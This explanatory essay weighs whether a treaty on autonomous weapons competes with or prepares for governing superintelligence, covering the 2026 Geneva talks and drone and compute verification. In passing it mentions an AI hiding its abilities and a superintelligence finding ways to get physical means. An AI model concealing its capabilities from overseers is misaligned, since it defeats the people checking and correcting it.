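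In 2021, Scott Alexander questioned whether worrying about one danger makes people neglect the other. He was responding to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had urged people to worry about existing AI instead of superintelligence. Alexander said people hardly ever argue this way about other subjects. For example, nobody says we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Someone who learns about one of these problems will probably take the other more seriously.

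The complaint that concern about one danger comes at the expense of the other makes more sense when people are dividing a fixed budget. If an airport has a set sum for security, money it spends on checking shoes can't also be spent on checking passenger lists.

### Money, staff and an hour with a president

Donations are limited at any moment, but the total can grow. Suppose fear of superintelligence leads donors to move $1 million away from work on autonomous weapons, but also attracts $4 million from people who had never given to either cause. Work on weapons loses nothing if it receives a quarter of the new money, but the complaint is right if it receives none. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth.

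Skilled people are harder to replace than money, but most of them can't move from one problem to the other. An expert on the laws of war may not be much help in finding out whether an AI is hiding its abilities, and few machine-learning researchers can negotiate a treaty. The two problems compete most for the time of the few people, such as Stuart Russell, whom governments want to hear on both. A week in Geneva takes him away from his research on controlling AI.

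The officials who discuss drones are mostly different from those who discuss advanced AI, so either group could work harder without taking much time from the other. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has recently met for about ten days a year. The UN also has a newer scientific panel on AI, but member states limited it to non-military uses. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts military systems.

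Concern about one danger can come at the expense of the other when heads of state have to make the decision. A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents may last a couple of hours and has to cover trade, Taiwan and much else. If there is time for only one item on AI, an agreement about drones could well displace one about superintelligence.

Several readers of Aguirre's post feared that a weak or badly written weapons treaty would use up political goodwill, annoying companies and governments and making them resist better rules on advanced AI later. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill is in fixed supply, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. The Cold War provides some evidence for his view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 and to ban biological weapons in 1972.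 But all three agreements may have resulted more from improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis than from the first making the others easier.

### Is a weapons treaty good practice?

If one treaty helped with both dangers, campaigners would have less reason to compete. Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence could do physical harm only if it had the right infrastructure, so people should do everything they can to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this argument but doubt that preventing such weapons would hold back a superintelligence for long, since it could probably find other ways to get what it needed.

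Aguirre thinks a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence, because the two problems have so much in common. Both tempt countries into a race that could leave everyone worse off, and both involve secrecy, powerful governments and machines that people may be unable to predict or control. He also writes that early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well. His argument doesn't depend on keeping weapons away from an AI.

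He doubts that countries could learn to cooperate on advanced AI in a hurry. Existing bodies that discuss AI tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part of cooperating. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start. In one survey, commissioned by campaigners against the weapons, 61 per cent of people opposed them and 22 per cent supported them. AI researchers mostly disliked them too, and few companies were yet making money from the kinds a treaty might ban.

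Kyle Bogosian agreed that people could learn something about advanced AI from autonomous weapons, but he opposed a ban. He argued that the world will want to develop advanced AI safely rather than ban it, so it should practise by making autonomous weapons safe, and a ban would remove that opportunity. Aguirre replied that no realistic treaty would ban everything, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. He added that governments would learn to decide together which choices people must not hand over to machines.

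Bogosian also asked what anyone had learned about governing AI from the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Aguirre thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that the world had learned something from it about controlling dangerous technology.

Both treaties have proved less encouraging than Aguirre hoped. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which it could hide partly because the convention does not provide for inspections. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa Treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they want mines to defend their borders. People designing a treaty on AI might still learn from these failures how agreements break down when a country feels threatened or expects to get away with cheating.

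Bogosian wrote in 2020 that AI weapons looked like a fairly easy subject for agreement, but correctly predicted that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". At the time, cheap drones had decided few battles. Six years later, Ukraine credits drones with most of the casualties it inflicts, and the companies that sell them have a great deal to lose from a treaty. If a treaty was ever easy to reach, it probably no longer is.

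Other readers of Aguirre's post questioned whether the practice would carry over, because a company might build the first very capable AI to do science or sell services, and rules about warfare would be poorly suited to that. Some also doubted that a treaty could draw a useful line. If it required a human to approve every attack, an army could have a soldier press "confirm" all day without understanding what the software had chosen. Aguirre agreed that drawing the line would be difficult, but said that experts he had brought together had produced plenty of good ideas.

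### Two more years in Geneva

The Geneva conference in November 2026 showed how hard the first step can be. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, which threw the five-day meeting into disarray from the start.

According to JURIST, the expert group now has a mandate to work out an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement.

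The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says of the same result that efforts "have run aground". The Red Cross regretted that states did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). The ambassador has a point, since the group has a deadline and a definite task, but Russia and the United States can block the final text as easily as they blocked the negotiations.

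Most governments would like to go further. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reports 98 in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wider support for a UN General Assembly resolution, which needs only a majority to pass. A resolution doesn't commit any state to sign a treaty, so the smaller number is probably the better guide to support for one.

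Those states could also write a treaty without the countries that object. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this with the Ottawa Treaty, after talks under the same Geneva convention produced only modest limits on mines. Russia never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Such a treaty on drones might discourage some governments and manufacturers, but it would leave out several of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale.

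Rules on the most advanced AI have developed almost the other way round. No group of diplomats has a mandate to draft a treaty on superintelligence. At a summit in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. It required nothing of them, and international promises since then have also been voluntary. But lawmakers have found it easier to impose duties on a few companies than on armies, including their own. The EU's AI Act and Californian law already place binding duties on companies that build the largest models, for instance to explain publicly how they manage the worst risks.

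The failure of the weapons talks in Geneva is only weak evidence that an agreement on superintelligence would fail. Russia did the most to block those talks, but it has no leading AI company, so the United States and China could make a useful agreement without it. However, those two countries have at least as much reason to distrust each other over superintelligence as over autonomous weapons, and far more money at stake.

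### Counting drones and counting chips

An agreement is more useful if each side can check that the other is keeping it. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors watch. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, which is the number of drones Ukraine makes in about two and a half hours.

Autonomous armed drones would be hard to identify by inspection even if there were few of them. Their motors, batteries, cameras and small computers are much like those in a drone for surveying crops, and universities, farm suppliers and delivery companies work on similar navigation software. Whether an armed drone chooses its own targets depends on its software, which the owner can replace after the inspection. A missing antenna suggests that a drone is autonomous, but drones that pilots control through fibre-optic cables don't need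 one either.

Inspectors could more easily check something physical. They could check compliance with a ban on armed drones below a certain weight, such as the one discussed at Max Tegmark's house in 2019, by weighing the drones they found. They could also look for very large stockpiles. Aguirre thinks this would be worthwhile even if criminals and amateurs continued to build autonomous weapons, because no amateur could build enough to kill a city's population. But any stockpile limit that allowed an army the millions of drones it uses in an ordinary war would also allow it enough for a massacre.

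The largest AI systems are much harder to hide. Suppose a company needs 10²⁷ operations to train a model and wants to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can sustain very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on such work. The company would need

10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = about 290,000 chips.

The chips would each use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 400 megawatts, as much as a few hundred thousand American homes. A foreign government could see the buildings and power lines by satellite, and could ask the few companies that make such chips where they had sent them.

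This advantage may not last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given ability to about a third every year. If that continued, a company could train an equally capable model with far fewer of the same chips:

| Years from now | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
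| 2 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 6 | 400 | 0.6 megawatts |

After four years the chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and after six a satellite would be no use for finding them. Better chips would shorten these times. The most capable AI at that time would probably still need an enormous data centre, so inspectors could keep monitoring the leading developers. But if a model trained with 10²⁷ operations were already dangerous, inspectors would have only a few years before many others could make one unnoticed.

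Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A company can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need records of what the chips ran, and companies would resist handing over their secrets. Once training is finished, someone can copy the model onto a few disks and carry them out of the building.

Weapons inspectors would therefore learn little about monitoring AI from counting drones. They might learn more from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the operator's records. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because better algorithms make the same amount of computing power three times as effective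 every year.
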